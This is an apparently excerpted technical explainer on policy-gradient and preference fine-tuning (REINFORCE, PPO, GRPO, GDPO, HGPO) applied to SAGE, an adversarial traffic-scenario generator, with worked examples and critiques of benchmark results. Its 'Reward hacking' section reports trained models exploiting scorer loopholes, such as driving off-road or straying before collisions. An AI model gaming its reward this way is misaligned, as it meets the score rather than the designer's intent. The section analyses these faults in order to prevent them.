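Reward-based fine-tuning uses the sizes of the scores, which DPO discards, and it draws new trajectories from the model throughout training.

### The REINFORCE gradient

A model's expected score is the sum of π_θ(τ) · r(τ) over all trajectories. Training changes only the probabilities in this sum, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Therefore

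∇E[r(τ)] = E[r(τ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ)].

This formula is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE draws a trajectory, scores it and makes it more probable in proportion to its score.

The formula contains no gradient of r, so the score can come from a collision check, a yes-or-no road test or a complete simulation. By contrast, KING, an earlier adversarial generator that Nie and colleagues use for comparison, passes gradients backwards through a differentiable model of a car's motion. REINFORCE still needs a scorer that works on any trajectory the model produces, and it needs trajectories freshly sampled from the current model, because the expectation is over that model's outputs. SAGE's formulas can score an adversary against the ego's recorded path without a simulator, but if the score depends on how the ego reacts, every trajectory needs its own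 simulation.

In the earlier simple model with one adjustable number per trajectory, A, B and C each start with a probability of one third. At equal weights they score 0.50, 1.00 and 0.12. All three scores are positive, so REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever trajectory it draws, even C. B's probability rises only on average, because drawing B produces a larger update.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every score removes much of this noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π_θ(τ) over the model's own trajectories zero. With the mean score of 0.54 as the baseline, the average push on B's number stays at 0.153, but its variance across draws falls from 0.135 to 0.014. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it is positive for trajectories that do better than expected and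 negative for those that do worse.

### PPO limits each update

Fresh trajectories are expensive when each one needs a simulation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses each batch for several updates. The model changes between these updates, so PPO weights each advantage A by the ratio ρ = π_θ/π_old, where π_old is the version of the model that drew the batch. It then maximises

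min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and B has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once B is 20% more probable than when the model drew it. If C has a negative advantage, it stops rising once C is 20% less probable. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero when an update has gone the wrong way, for example by making C more probable.

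Clipping restrains a whole trajectory less than these figures suggest. In token-based models it usually applies to each move separately, so if sixteen moves each become 20% more likely, the whole trajectory can become about 18 times as likely. π_old is also updated for each batch, so clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move from its starting point over training. The KL penalty against the frozen reference model limits that total change.

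PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected score. The critic uses memory and computation, and its predictions have to stay accurate as the model changes.

### GRPO compares trajectories from one scene

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in language models, does without the critic. It draws a group of G trajectories for the same scene and calculates each advantage from the group's own scores:

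A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, along with a KL penalty of weight β. The standard deviation here divides by G, as in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025).

A, B and C have a mean score of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so their advantages are −0.12, 1.28 and −1.16. Training strongly raises the probability of B, lowers that of C and gives A little weight. If A scored 0.99, the advantages would be 0.69, 0.72 and −1.41, and training would push up the probabilities of A and B almost equally. DPO and IPO would treat the two cases alike.

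However, GRPO keeps only the relative gaps between scores, so multiplying every score by ten or adding 100 to each leaves the advantages unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun show that this normalisation also changes the policy that training converges to. If clipping is ignored, that policy is not the exponential reweighting of the reference model that DPO's derivation assumes. In the example, with very large groups and a β of 0.5, their analysis gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.90 and 0.04, compared with 0.24, 0.65 and 0.11 at the KL-penalised optimum.

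One reason is that the spread of scores shrinks as the model concentrates on B, so dividing by that spread magnifies the remaining differences. The other is that GRPO's usual penalty behaves like a KL divergence with the two models swapped. Vojnovic and Yun find that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL divergence restores the original optimum. A value of β that works for one method may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

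### A large penalty drowns the trade-off

D, which cuts across a traffic island, shows a drawback of normalising within a group. SAGE's settings include a 50-point penalty for crossing a solid line. Subtracting this from D's equal-weight score of 3.50 gives −46.50.

| Trajectories in the group | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.12 | 1.28 | −1.16 | – |
| All four, no road penalty | −0.59 | −0.21 | −0.88 | 1.68 |
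| All four, 50-point road penalty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | −1.73 |

Without a road penalty, training would favour D most. The penalty corrects this, but it raises the standard deviation from 0.36 to about 20. The gap between B's advantage and C's falls from 2.44 to 0.04, so the update teaches the model to avoid D but teaches it almost nothing about danger and realism.

The problem shrinks as the model learns to stay on the road, but it can last a long time. If one trajectory in ten is infeasible, 97% of groups of 32 contain at least one infeasible trajectory, and 28% still do when the rate falls to one in a hundred. A single trajectory like D in a group of 32 raises the standard deviation to about 8.

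Training on pairs avoids this problem because the first step of DPO counts only wins and losses. Wins minus losses come to 3 for B, 1 for A, −1 for C and −3 for D. D's deficit of more than 46 points counts no more than the half-point gap between A and B. Ignoring magnitude therefore also helps, by stopping a constraint from overwhelming the trade-offs.

### Groups and trajectories that give a poor signal

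If every trajectory in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward counted only collisions and 2% of the model's trajectories ended in one, about half of all groups of 32 would contain no collision and so provide no training signal. SAGE gives partial credit for near misses, which prevents most exact ties.

Partial credit creates a different problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial differences in reward into large differences in advantage. For example, two equally smooth trajectories that pass 40 and 50 metres from the ego have adversarial rewards of about 0.0003 and 0.00005. In a group of two, their advantages are still 1 and −1, the same as for a collision and a near miss.

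Some developers therefore leave out the division. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, subtract only the mean when they tune a traffic simulator with GRPO. They found the division unstable because limited computing power keeps their groups small and missing recordings leave some moves without a reward. In the example with D, leaving out the division would preserve the full gap of 0.88 between B's score and C's, but that scene's update would be far larger than the updates from scenes without an infeasible trajectory.

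Longer trajectories make the training signal noisier. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of one term per move, and one score multiplies the whole sum. If a swerve in the third second causes a collision, training lowers the probability of that swerve and of every irrelevant move before and after it. When the score depends little on any single move, the variance of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of moves. Wang and colleagues reduce this noise by giving each move its own reward and comparing it with the rewards at the same moment in the other simulations.

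The realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is an even sparser reward, because it gives one number for 32 simulations of a scene. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) turn this score into 32 rewards by removing each simulation in turn and measuring how the score changes. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the variance of this reward falls with the square of the number of simulations. Part of that fall happens only because each simulation contributes less to the score of a larger group.

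### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Reward-based fine-tuning is prone to this because it reinforces any trajectory that the scorer overrates and then samples more like it. For example, if the score doesn't check whether vehicles stay on the road, an adversary can earn a high score by driving over traffic islands.

A reward that looks sensible can also contain loopholes. Wang and colleagues multiply a safety term by a realism term. The safety term is 1 if a vehicle avoids collision and −1 if it does not, and the realism term falls from 1 towards 0 as the vehicle moves away from its recorded position. The product rewards a vehicle that avoids collision for staying close to the recording. But a colliding vehicle scores higher the further it has strayed, because a collision at the recorded position earns −1 while one far away earns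 almost 0.

Ahmadi and colleagues object to using distance from the recording as a reward even without this reversal. Once a simulated car is in a dangerous situation that never occurred in the log, returning abruptly to the recorded path may not be the most realistic action.

A model trained with DPO can learn the same faults if a flawed score ranks its training pairs. When Nie and colleagues removed the map constraint from SAGE's preference training, the model began to take off-road shortcuts. A fixed dataset limits the problem because it contains only the loopholes that the original model had already found, whereas a model that keeps generating its own training data can find new ones.

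### Collapse onto one behaviour

Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of what a model produces. Suppose two attacks have the same score, but the model gives one a probability of 0.30 and the other 0.01. In the simple model, the expected REINFORCE push on each trajectory's number is its probability times its advantage, so the common attack gets a push 30 times as strong. The KL-penalised optimum would keep the two attacks in their original ratio, but the model can stop producing the rare one before training reaches that optimum. An adversary that collapsed this way would keep testing the ego for the same weakness.

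The clearest measurements come from language models. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Average accuracy rose from 38.4% to 61.8%, but the share of problems solved at least once fell from 85.3% to 80.8%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, but stopped solving some that it had solved only occasionally. After training on a different dataset, the share solved at least once rose instead, to 87.3%.

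*F-GRPO* (2026) offers similar evidence, comparing GRPO with a modified version on problems from another competition, AIME 2024. With one attempt per problem, the two score similarly, at 15.0% and 15.9%. With 32 attempts, GRPO reaches 29.0% and the modified version 34.6%, which suggests that ordinary GRPO had lost some less common solutions.

The KL penalty is one defence, because it penalises the loss of behaviour that is common in the reference model. Wang and colleagues also widen the sampling. Their simulator uses more candidate moves when the model's predictions are uncertain, so groups include plausible moves that a fixed shortlist would miss.

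### Normalising each reward separately

Combining several rewards before normalisation can erase differences in how well samples meet the objectives. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two yes-or-no rewards and groups of two samples. In one group, the first sample earns neither reward and the second earns one, for totals of 0 and 1. In another group, the first sample again earns neither but the second earns both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both groups, although the second group contains a better answer.

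Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

A_i = w_1 · (r_1,i − mean(r_1))/std(r_1) + … + w_n · (r_n,i − mean(r_n))/std(r_n).

Normalising again across the whole batch keeps the size of the updates stable. In the example above, the advantages become −1 and 1 for the first group and −2 and 2 for the second.

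GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. With equal weights, it gives zero advantages to three samples that score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, for a total of 1 each. The second reward is the exact opposite of the first, so the two normalised rewards cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe this example but say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, which is incorrect when the weights are equal.

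For the four trajectories, separate normalisation stops the road penalty from dominating the other objectives, because a yes-or-no road test gives the same normalised values whether the penalty is 5 points or 50. But if danger, realism and the road test all have a weight of 1, the advantages are −0.57 for A, 0.53 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.02 for D, so the infeasible D ranks above A. Doubling the weight of the road test changes the advantages to 0.01, 1.11, 0.63 and −1.75, which puts D last and leaves the differences among the other three unchanged.

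Separate normalisation also makes the balance between danger and realism depend on which other trajectories the model drew. Without D in the group, GDPO would rank A above C. Adding D widens the spread of the danger scores and narrows the spread of the realism penalties, so realism counts for more and C moves ahead of A.

GDPO usually outperformed GRPO in Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments, often by a modest margin. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format. That result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' experience, though their setting was different because their traffic simulator multiplied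 its objectives into one reward.

Another experiment rewarded models that solve maths problems for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the models learned to stay under the limit within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit, and a clear change appeared only at 0.25. When one objective is much easier than another, the weights may not reflect the developer's priorities.

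Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% when answers earned the length reward only if they were correct. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6% before training.

A developer could apply the same idea to an adversary by giving infeasible trajectories no adversarial reward. At equal weights, D would then score −0.50, and ordinary GRPO would give A, B, C and D advantages of 0.40, 1.31, −0.29 and −1.43. This puts D last without a huge penalty, but it would not do so at every weighting. With weights of 0.1 for attack and 0.9 for realism, D would score −0.90 and rank above the violent but feasible A, which would score −3.90.

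### Constraints with learned multipliers

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can state how often the model may break each rule. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt GRPO to this approach. They seek the model that maximises

J_R − Σ λ_k · (J_k − d_k),

where J_R is the expected main reward, J_k is the rate at which the model breaks rule k, and d_k is the permitted rate. Each multiplier λ_k works as an adjustable weight. It rises while the model breaks rule k too often and falls once the model complies. Girgis and colleagues also scale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to one.

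Ordinary GRPO interferes with these multipliers. Girgis and colleagues prove that if training combines the objectives before normalising, each objective's effective weight is its nominal weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. In the worked example, danger and realism each have a nominal weight of 0.5. Their effective weights are about 3.1 and 2.9 in the group of A, B and C, but fall to about 0.07 and 0.05 when the group also includes D, with its 50-point penalty. Constrained GRPO therefore normalises each objective first, as GDPO does, and then applies the multipliers.

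Their main test used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark for self-driving planners. They started from a vision-language model already trained to drive by imitation. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities, and the constraints required the planner to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on drivable road and drive in the right direction in 99% of scenes. These are the results on recorded scenes:

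| Training | Stays on road | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.625 | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| GRPO, weight of 0.8 on road | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 |
| Same weights, normalised separately | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| GRPO on the overall score itself | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constrained, combined first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
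| Constrained, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with the same constraints | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

GRPO with fixed weights made the planner cover more ground but leave the road more often, even when staying on the road had 80% of the weight. Training directly on the benchmark's overall score lowered that score. The score is zero if the planner breaks any of the main rules, so training doesn't reward the planner for breaking fewer of them unless it breaks none.

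The constrained version had the best overall score on recorded scenes, but it made somewhat less progress and fell well short of the 99% target for staying on the road. On synthetic scenes that test recovery from mistakes, PPO with the same constraints did slightly better, scoring 0.536 against 0.516. Learned multipliers therefore make violations rarer, but a developer who needs every trajectory to be feasible would still have to filter the output.

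Girgis and colleagues also compared their constrained method with GDPO on school mathematics problems, using language models of three sizes. At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model answered 88.7% of problems correctly and the GDPO model 76.8%, though the GDPO model's answers were about half as long. Part of the difference comes from the choice of objective, because the constrained method treated correctness as a requirement and brevity as the goal.

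### How far GRPO resembles DPO

Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO is secretly a form of DPO. Suppose every sample either succeeds or fails, and a group of G contains m successes and n failures. The advantages are √(n/m) for successes and −√(m/n) for failures. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient becomes

(√(mn)/G) · (average ∇ log π_θ over successes − average ∇ log π_θ over failures).

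This equals an average over every pairing of a success with a failure. Each pairing contributes the difference between two log-probability gradients, which is also the core of DPO's gradient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that under these conditions the two methods' gradients differ only in the positive weights on the pairs. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the same contrast between successes and failures for the clipped objective.

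If GRPO learns mainly from comparing good and bad samples, a group of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues tested this on three language models. With two samples per question instead of sixteen, GRPO kept 98.1% of the average performance while using 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. Some individual scores dropped further. For one model, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 46.8% with two samples and 56.4% with sixteen.

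Vojnovic and Yun show that when a group has only two samples, the advantages are always 1 and −1. They therefore ignore the size of the gap between graded scores, as DPO pairs do. Larger groups preserve this information. Wu and colleagues restrict their analysis to success-or-failure rewards and leave continuous rewards to later work. Danger and realism are both continuous, so the equivalence does not cover the trade-off between them.

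DPO gives a pair less weight as the tuned model ranks it more correctly relative to the reference model. In GRPO, a pair's weight depends instead on the mix of successes and failures in the current group, and is largest when there are equal numbers of each. GRPO uses the reference model only in its separate KL penalty.

Sampling from the current model gives GRPO a stopping point that DPO lacks when it trains on a fixed set of consistent pairs. Suppose a scene has only two possible trajectories, A and B, which are equally probable under the reference model, and B is always preferred. DPO pushes B's probability towards 1 whatever the value of β. For GRPO with two samples per group and a β of 0.5, Vojnovic and Yun's analysis gives B a final probability of about 0.81. As A becomes rarer, more groups contain only B and so give no reward signal. The KL penalty continues to act and eventually balances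 the remaining push towards B.

*AMIR-GRPO* (2026) combines the two methods by ranking the samples in each GRPO group and adding a DPO-style term for the resulting pairs.

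## Standard DPO and group-based pairs in adversarial scenario generation

Nie and colleagues trained SAGE's adversary on preference pairs, using hierarchical group-based preference optimisation (HGPO) instead of standard DPO. HGPO keeps the DPO loss but uses a different method for choosing the pairs.

### The problem with one pair per scene

The simplest way to use DPO here is to sample many trajectories for a scene, score them and train the model to prefer the best to the worst. Nie and colleagues object that this discards the information in the other samples.

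A heavy road penalty makes the problem worse. In the worked example with equal weights and the 50-point road penalty, B is the best trajectory and D is the worst, so the only pair is B over D. This pair contains no comparison of danger with realism among the three feasible trajectories. Almost any scene with an infeasible candidate will produce a pair like this.

Training on this pair can even push the model towards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the earlier model, whose score is a × reward − b × penalty, also subtracts c if a trajectory leaves the road, and all three weights start at zero. B and D have the same realism penalty, but D's reward is 5 points higher. Training the model to prefer B to D therefore lowers a five times as fast as it raises c, and leaves b at zero. The model learns mainly to avoid danger, and the near miss C becomes its most likely trajectory.

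A developer could remove infeasible trajectories before choosing the best and worst. The pair would then be B over C, which does concern the trade-off. But A would provide no training signal, so the model would never learn to stay on the road.

### How HGPO builds its pairs

For each scene, HGPO works as follows:

1. Sample 32 trajectories from the model.
2. Split them into feasible and infeasible ones.
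3. Pair feasible trajectories with infeasible ones, and always prefer the feasible one.
4. Pair feasible trajectories with each other, and prefer the one with the higher weighted score if the gap exceeds a margin of 0.2.
5. Keep at most eight pairs and apply the DPO loss to them with a β of 0.05.

The worked example gives six pairs. The feasible trajectories A, B and C each beat D, whatever D's score. B also beats A by 0.50, A beats C by 0.38 and B beats C by 0.88, and all three gaps exceed the margin. These pairs correct the wrong lesson above, because the three-weight model can satisfy all six only if a, b and c are positive, so that it favours danger and penalises both implausible motion and leaving the road.

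Eight pairs are a small sample of the 496 possible in a group of 32. If 29 trajectories are feasible, 87 pairs concern the road and up to 406 concern the trade-off, so a uniform draw of eight would include one or two road pairs on average. The pseudocode doesn't specify the mix. It adds the road pairs first, so an implementation that kept only the first eight pairs could include few or no trade-off pairs in scenes with many infeasible samples.

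The margin excludes near ties, which standard DPO treats as certain preferences. If A scored 0.99, HGPO would drop the pair B over A but keep A over C and B over C, so neither A nor B would be preferred to the other. The margin also excludes pairs of harmless trajectories that differ only trivially. With a weight of 0.9 on danger, a near miss must bring the vehicles' centres within about 7.5 metres to earn 0.2. Two equally smooth trajectories that pass at 40 and 50 metres therefore never form a pair, whereas GRPO can push them strongly apart.

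But the margin is only a threshold, so HGPO ignores a gap of 0.19 and treats gaps of 0.21 and 5 alike at the first step. The weights also affect what counts as a near tie. Two equally realistic collisions must be about 0.18 seconds apart to form a pair when the weight on danger is 0.9, and 1.6 seconds apart when it is 0.1.

Nie and colleagues tested several margins and got the worst learning curve with a margin of zero. Values from 0.2 to 1.0 did clearly better and gave similar results, while 2.0 was slightly worse because it removed too many pairs. They attribute the poor result at zero to noisy preferences. A scoring formula has no noise in the usual sense, so a better explanation may be that DPO treats near ties as certain preferences.

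### CAT, GOOSE and the other generators

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned DenseTNT on 370 Waymo scenes from a set of 500 used in earlier research, leaving out those where the adversary's recorded trajectory was very short or already broke the map rules. They trained two models over 200 passes through the scenes, one with weights of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on realism and the other with the weights reversed. SAGE can blend the two models after training. To generate a scene, it draws a set of candidates and picks the one that scores best under the user's chosen weights. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use the most aggressive setting, which ranks candidates by danger alone.

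*CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the closest comparison because it uses the same pretrained DenseTNT without tuning it. It takes 32 candidate trajectories and multiplies each one's probability under the motion model by 0.99^k, where k is the number of tenths of a second before the candidate hits the ego vehicle. A candidate that never hits the ego vehicle gets zero. The adversary follows the candidate with the highest product.

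The motion model's probability is CAT's only protection against implausible driving, and it is a weak one. If the model gave all four trajectories in the worked example the same probability, the collision factors would be 0.85 for D, 0.73 for A, 0.57 for B and zero for C, and CAT would pick D. It would switch to B only if the model gave B at least 1.5 times the probability of D. If only one candidate hits the ego, CAT picks it, however improbable.

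*GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024), the reinforcement-learning baseline, differs from SAGE in almost every aspect of its design. It represents the adversary's whole trajectory as a smooth curve with five control points. A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly adjusts these points, simulates the scene and observes the result. The agent receives a reward of −1 after every attempt until the scene meets a stated goal, and then 0. One such goal is zero distance to the ego, with acceleration no higher than 8 m/s² and a steering angle no larger than 0.7 radians. GOOSE has no pretrained motion model and no KL penalty, and none of its published goals involves the road edge.

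The other baselines are SEAL, a rule-based attacker that bends the adversary's path towards the ego's, and two methods that optimise one trajectory at a time, KING and AdvTrajOpt. Nie and colleagues reimplemented the core mechanism of both KING and AdvTrajOpt, using a weighted sum of danger, realism and map compliance as the objective.

### Results against a replayed ego

In the first test, the ego vehicle follows its recorded path and cannot react. The table gives four average penalties and the share of scenes with a collision.

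| Generator | Collisions | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty | Object-crash penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 2.80 | 5.61 | 1.73 | 7.72 |
| CAT | 95% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 2.47 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 76% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70% | 4.50 | 2.78 | 2.55 | 10.16 |
| SEAL | 64% | 3.02 | 2.42 | 2.73 | 11.61 |
| KING | 41% | 5.88 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 6.06 |
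| GOOSE | 36% | 4.72 | 21.32 | 4.43 | 14.48 |
| SAGE, realism only | 16% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

SAGE collides with the ego vehicle less often than CAT but breaks the map rules far less. Each line crossing carries a 50-point penalty, so SAGE's average penalty of 1.08 corresponds to 8 crossings in 369 scenes, compared with 67 in 369 for CAT and 106 in 366 for GOOSE.

The Wasserstein distance between KING's speeds and those in logged traffic is 255.5, while every other generator scores between 6 and 10, which suggests a fault in the rebuilt version or in the measurement. The collision rate understates the performance of *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), whose score is designed to reward forcing the ego to brake or swerve as well as coming close to a collision.

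A more serious problem is that Nie and colleagues tuned and tested SAGE on the same 370 scenes. Tuning exposed the model to each road layout and each adversary's starting position 200 times, and probably to the replayed ego's path too. CAT's untuned model had no such exposure. SAGE may therefore perform worse on new scenes, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

The experiments also lack a simple control that removes the untuned DenseTNT's infeasible candidates and ranks the rest by SAGE's score. This control might do well. When Nie and colleagues trained SAGE without any realism penalty, its behavioural penalty rose only to 1.97, far below CAT's 8.94, so the realism term in training cannot explain most of the difference from CAT. HGPO's road pairs may explain some of it, but SAGE also bypasses the filtering step that normally keeps DenseTNT's candidates varied by dropping end points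 close to a higher-scoring one. Without that step, SAGE may have fewer odd trajectories to pick from.

### Results against egos that react

The other three egos can respond to the attack. One is a policy that Nie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary traffic. Another is the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard car-following rule that here can also change lanes. The last is a rule-based expert that predicts collisions and slows down.

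| Generator | Trained policy | IDM | Rule-based expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 66% | 61% | 24% |
| CAT | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| SEAL | 31% | 34% | 19% |
| SAGE, most aggressive | 28% | 34% | 20% |
| GOOSE | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| SAGE, realism only | 11% | 14% | 5% |

CAT's lead over SAGE shrinks from 19 percentage points against the replayed ego to 10 against IDM and 2 against the trained policy, and disappears against the expert. Many of CAT's hits on the replayed ego evidently depend on the ego holding its course. Against the other three egos, SAGE's line-crossing penalty stays between 1.09 and 1.37, while CAT's ranges from 6.97 to 9.65.

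In the last row, which serves as a baseline, the adversary puts no weight on danger, yet the trained policy still collides in 11% of scenes. Some of every generator's successes are therefore collisions that a fairly ordinary scene would also have produced.

Zhang and colleagues report much higher collision rates for CAT in tests on 100 scenes. When CAT had one earlier run of the ego to plan against, it caused collisions in 71% of scenes with IDM and 62% with a trained policy. With five runs, the rates were 86% and 69%. But their IDM ego also crashed in 34% of unaltered scenes, so their egos were probably more prone to crashing or their scenes harder. Nie and colleagues give every generator a single run, which is fair between methods but leaves out a feature that helps CAT against reactive egos.

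### Feasibility as a rule and as a penalty

Nie and colleagues also removed parts of SAGE one at a time. The numbers in brackets are violations over 369 scenes, converted from the average penalties at 10 points for hitting an object and 50 for crossing a line.

| Version | Collisions with ego | Adversarial reward | Object-crash penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 76.2% | 4.12 | 0.73 (27) | 1.08 (8) |
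| Weighted map penalty instead of rule | 78.1% | 4.12 | 1.17 (43) | 1.49 (11) |
| No map rule or penalty | 66.4% | 3.84 | 3.85 (142) | 11.65 (86) |
| No realism penalty | 77.8% | 4.31 | 0.71 (26) | 1.76 (13) |

Training needs some form of map constraint, because line crossings rise more than tenfold without one. The collision rate also falls, which is surprising because dropping a constraint should make attacking easier. One possible reason is that an adversary that hits 142 objects sometimes fails to reach the ego vehicle.

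The case for a strict rule over a weighted penalty is much weaker. The penalty version crosses three more lines and hits the ego in seven more scenes, but both differences could be due to chance. Its adversarial reward is only 0.006 lower. The gap in object crashes, 43 against 27, is larger. Nie and colleagues also report that the rule kept nearly 90% of samples feasible during training and gave higher rewards than the penalty.

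The two versions are so close because the DPO loss uses only the order of the scores. A penalty large enough to put D last therefore produces the same six pairs as the rule. The versions differ only when the penalty is too small to outweigh the rest of the score, or when both trajectories in a pair are infeasible. This may be why results worsened more for object crashes than for line crossings. A dangerous but infeasible trajectory can outrank an implausible feasible one much more easily under a 10-point penalty than under a 50-point one.

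Separating feasibility from the score therefore matters most for best-against-worst DPO and GRPO, where a heavy penalty obscures the trade-off between objectives. HGPO with a weighted penalty avoids this problem by using many pairs.

Even with the rule, training makes infeasible trajectories rarer but does not eliminate them. SAGE's chosen trajectories still crossed 8 lines and hit 27 objects. A developer who wants no infeasible trajectories could apply the same feasibility test to the candidates before choosing one. If about 90% of the 32 candidates pass, nearly every scene will have a feasible one.

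### How strong the case against standard DPO is

Nie and colleagues list a version with standard DPO among their ablations, but their table of results has no row for it. They compare it with HGPO using training curves, in which HGPO's loss falls faster and fluctuates less. The curves don't show the collision rate, realism penalty or number of line crossings for a finished DPO model.

The loss curves are also hard to compare. An average over eight pairs fluctuates less than a single pair, even if the model isn't learning more. The two methods also average over different pairs. The best and worst trajectories are further apart than most pairs, so an equal loss doesn't necessarily mean an equally good adversary.

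HGPO does use generated trajectories more efficiently than standard DPO. A developer who wants the best and worst of 32 trajectories must generate and score all 32, so using eight pairs instead of one adds little work. Over 200 passes through 370 scenes, HGPO can use up to 592,000 pairs, while DPO uses 74,000.

It is less clear whether HGPO learns faster because it uses more pairs. Nie and colleagues call HGPO an offline method, which usually means training on a fixed dataset. But their pseudocode samples each group from the latest version of the model, so the pairs change as the model improves. If the DPO version used a fixed set of pairs, HGPO's faster learning may come partly from training on more recent samples. A fair test would compare one pair with eight under the same sampling scheme, and then compare fixed pairs with newly sampled ones.

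The experiments provide even less evidence about reward-based fine-tuning. GOOSE is the only generator in the comparison that relies mainly on reinforcement learning to choose an attack, and its poor results have several possible causes unrelated to learning from scores. Nie and colleagues used a released model that Stoler and colleagues had trained against IDM for their own comparison, allowing five attempts per scene. Ransiek and colleagues had allowed up to 200. Because the reward stays at −1 until the goal is met, GOOSE may often use up its five attempts before finding a suitable trajectory. Its goal also did not include staying on the road.

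GOOSE also did badly in Stoler and colleagues' tests. Its adversaries' out-of-road rates were much further from those of recorded traffic (0.482) than CAT's were (0.074). This confirms that the released model performs poorly, but Nie and colleagues did not test the two training methods directly, which would require applying GRPO to DenseTNT with the same scenes, scores and groups of 32.

### Training the ego on generated scenes

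A generator is also useful if an ego trained on its scenes drives better. Nie and colleagues trained egos by reinforcement learning on 300 scenes and tested them on the other 70. The table gives the collision rate, then the average share of the route completed.

| Ego trained on | SAGE scenes | CAT scenes | Rule-based scenes | Recorded scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% / 69% | 31% / 68% | 33% / 66% | 16% / 77% |
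| CAT | 37% / 58% | 30% / 66% | 39% / 63% | 18% / 67% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% / 50% | 35% / 57% | 29% / 56% | 13% / 63% |
| Recorded scenes only | 44% / 62% | 45% / 67% | 46% / 64% | 23% / 72% |

The ego trained with each generator has the lowest collision rate on that generator's scenes, though the SAGE-trained and CAT-trained egos are almost level on CAT scenes. The SAGE-trained ego completes the most of its route in every column. The ego trained on rule-based attacks has the fewest collisions on recorded scenes, but part of this comes from cautious driving, since it drives at about two-thirds of the SAGE-trained ego's speed and covers less of the route.

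SAGE's lead may come as much from the training schedule as from its adversaries. The chance of meeting an adversary rises from 10% to 90% by the halfway point, and the weight on danger rises from 0.5 to 1.0 over training. CAT and the rule-based attacker have no comparable setting for making attacks gradually stronger. To separate the two effects, Nie and colleagues would have had to train another ego with SAGE's attacks at a constant strength. SAGE's motion model had also already trained on all 370 scenes, including the 70 test scenes, which were new only to the ego.

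Zhang and colleagues' experiments support one part of the approach, aiming each attack at the ego's current behaviour. An ego trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 43.3% of CAT's test scenes. Training on attacks prepared in advance against the recorded ego reduced this to 37.0%, and training on attacks that CAT kept updating reduced it to 28.2%. Route completion on recorded scenes hardly changed, at 72.5% with updated attacks and 72.9% without any. In Nie and colleagues' tests, by contrast, training with CAT reduced completion on recorded scenes from 72% to 67%.

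Stoler and colleagues ran a harder test on real recorded scenes that they had selected for danger. No generator had altered these scenes, so none had an advantage. Egos trained with SEAL reached their destination in 38% of the scenes, compared with 28% for egos trained without adversaries, 24% for those trained with CAT and 19% for those trained with GOOSE. In this test, egos trained with CAT or GOOSE, whose adversaries were less realistic, did worse than egos trained without adversaries. SAGE has not had an equivalent test, since Nie and colleagues did not choose their recorded scenes for danger to the ego.

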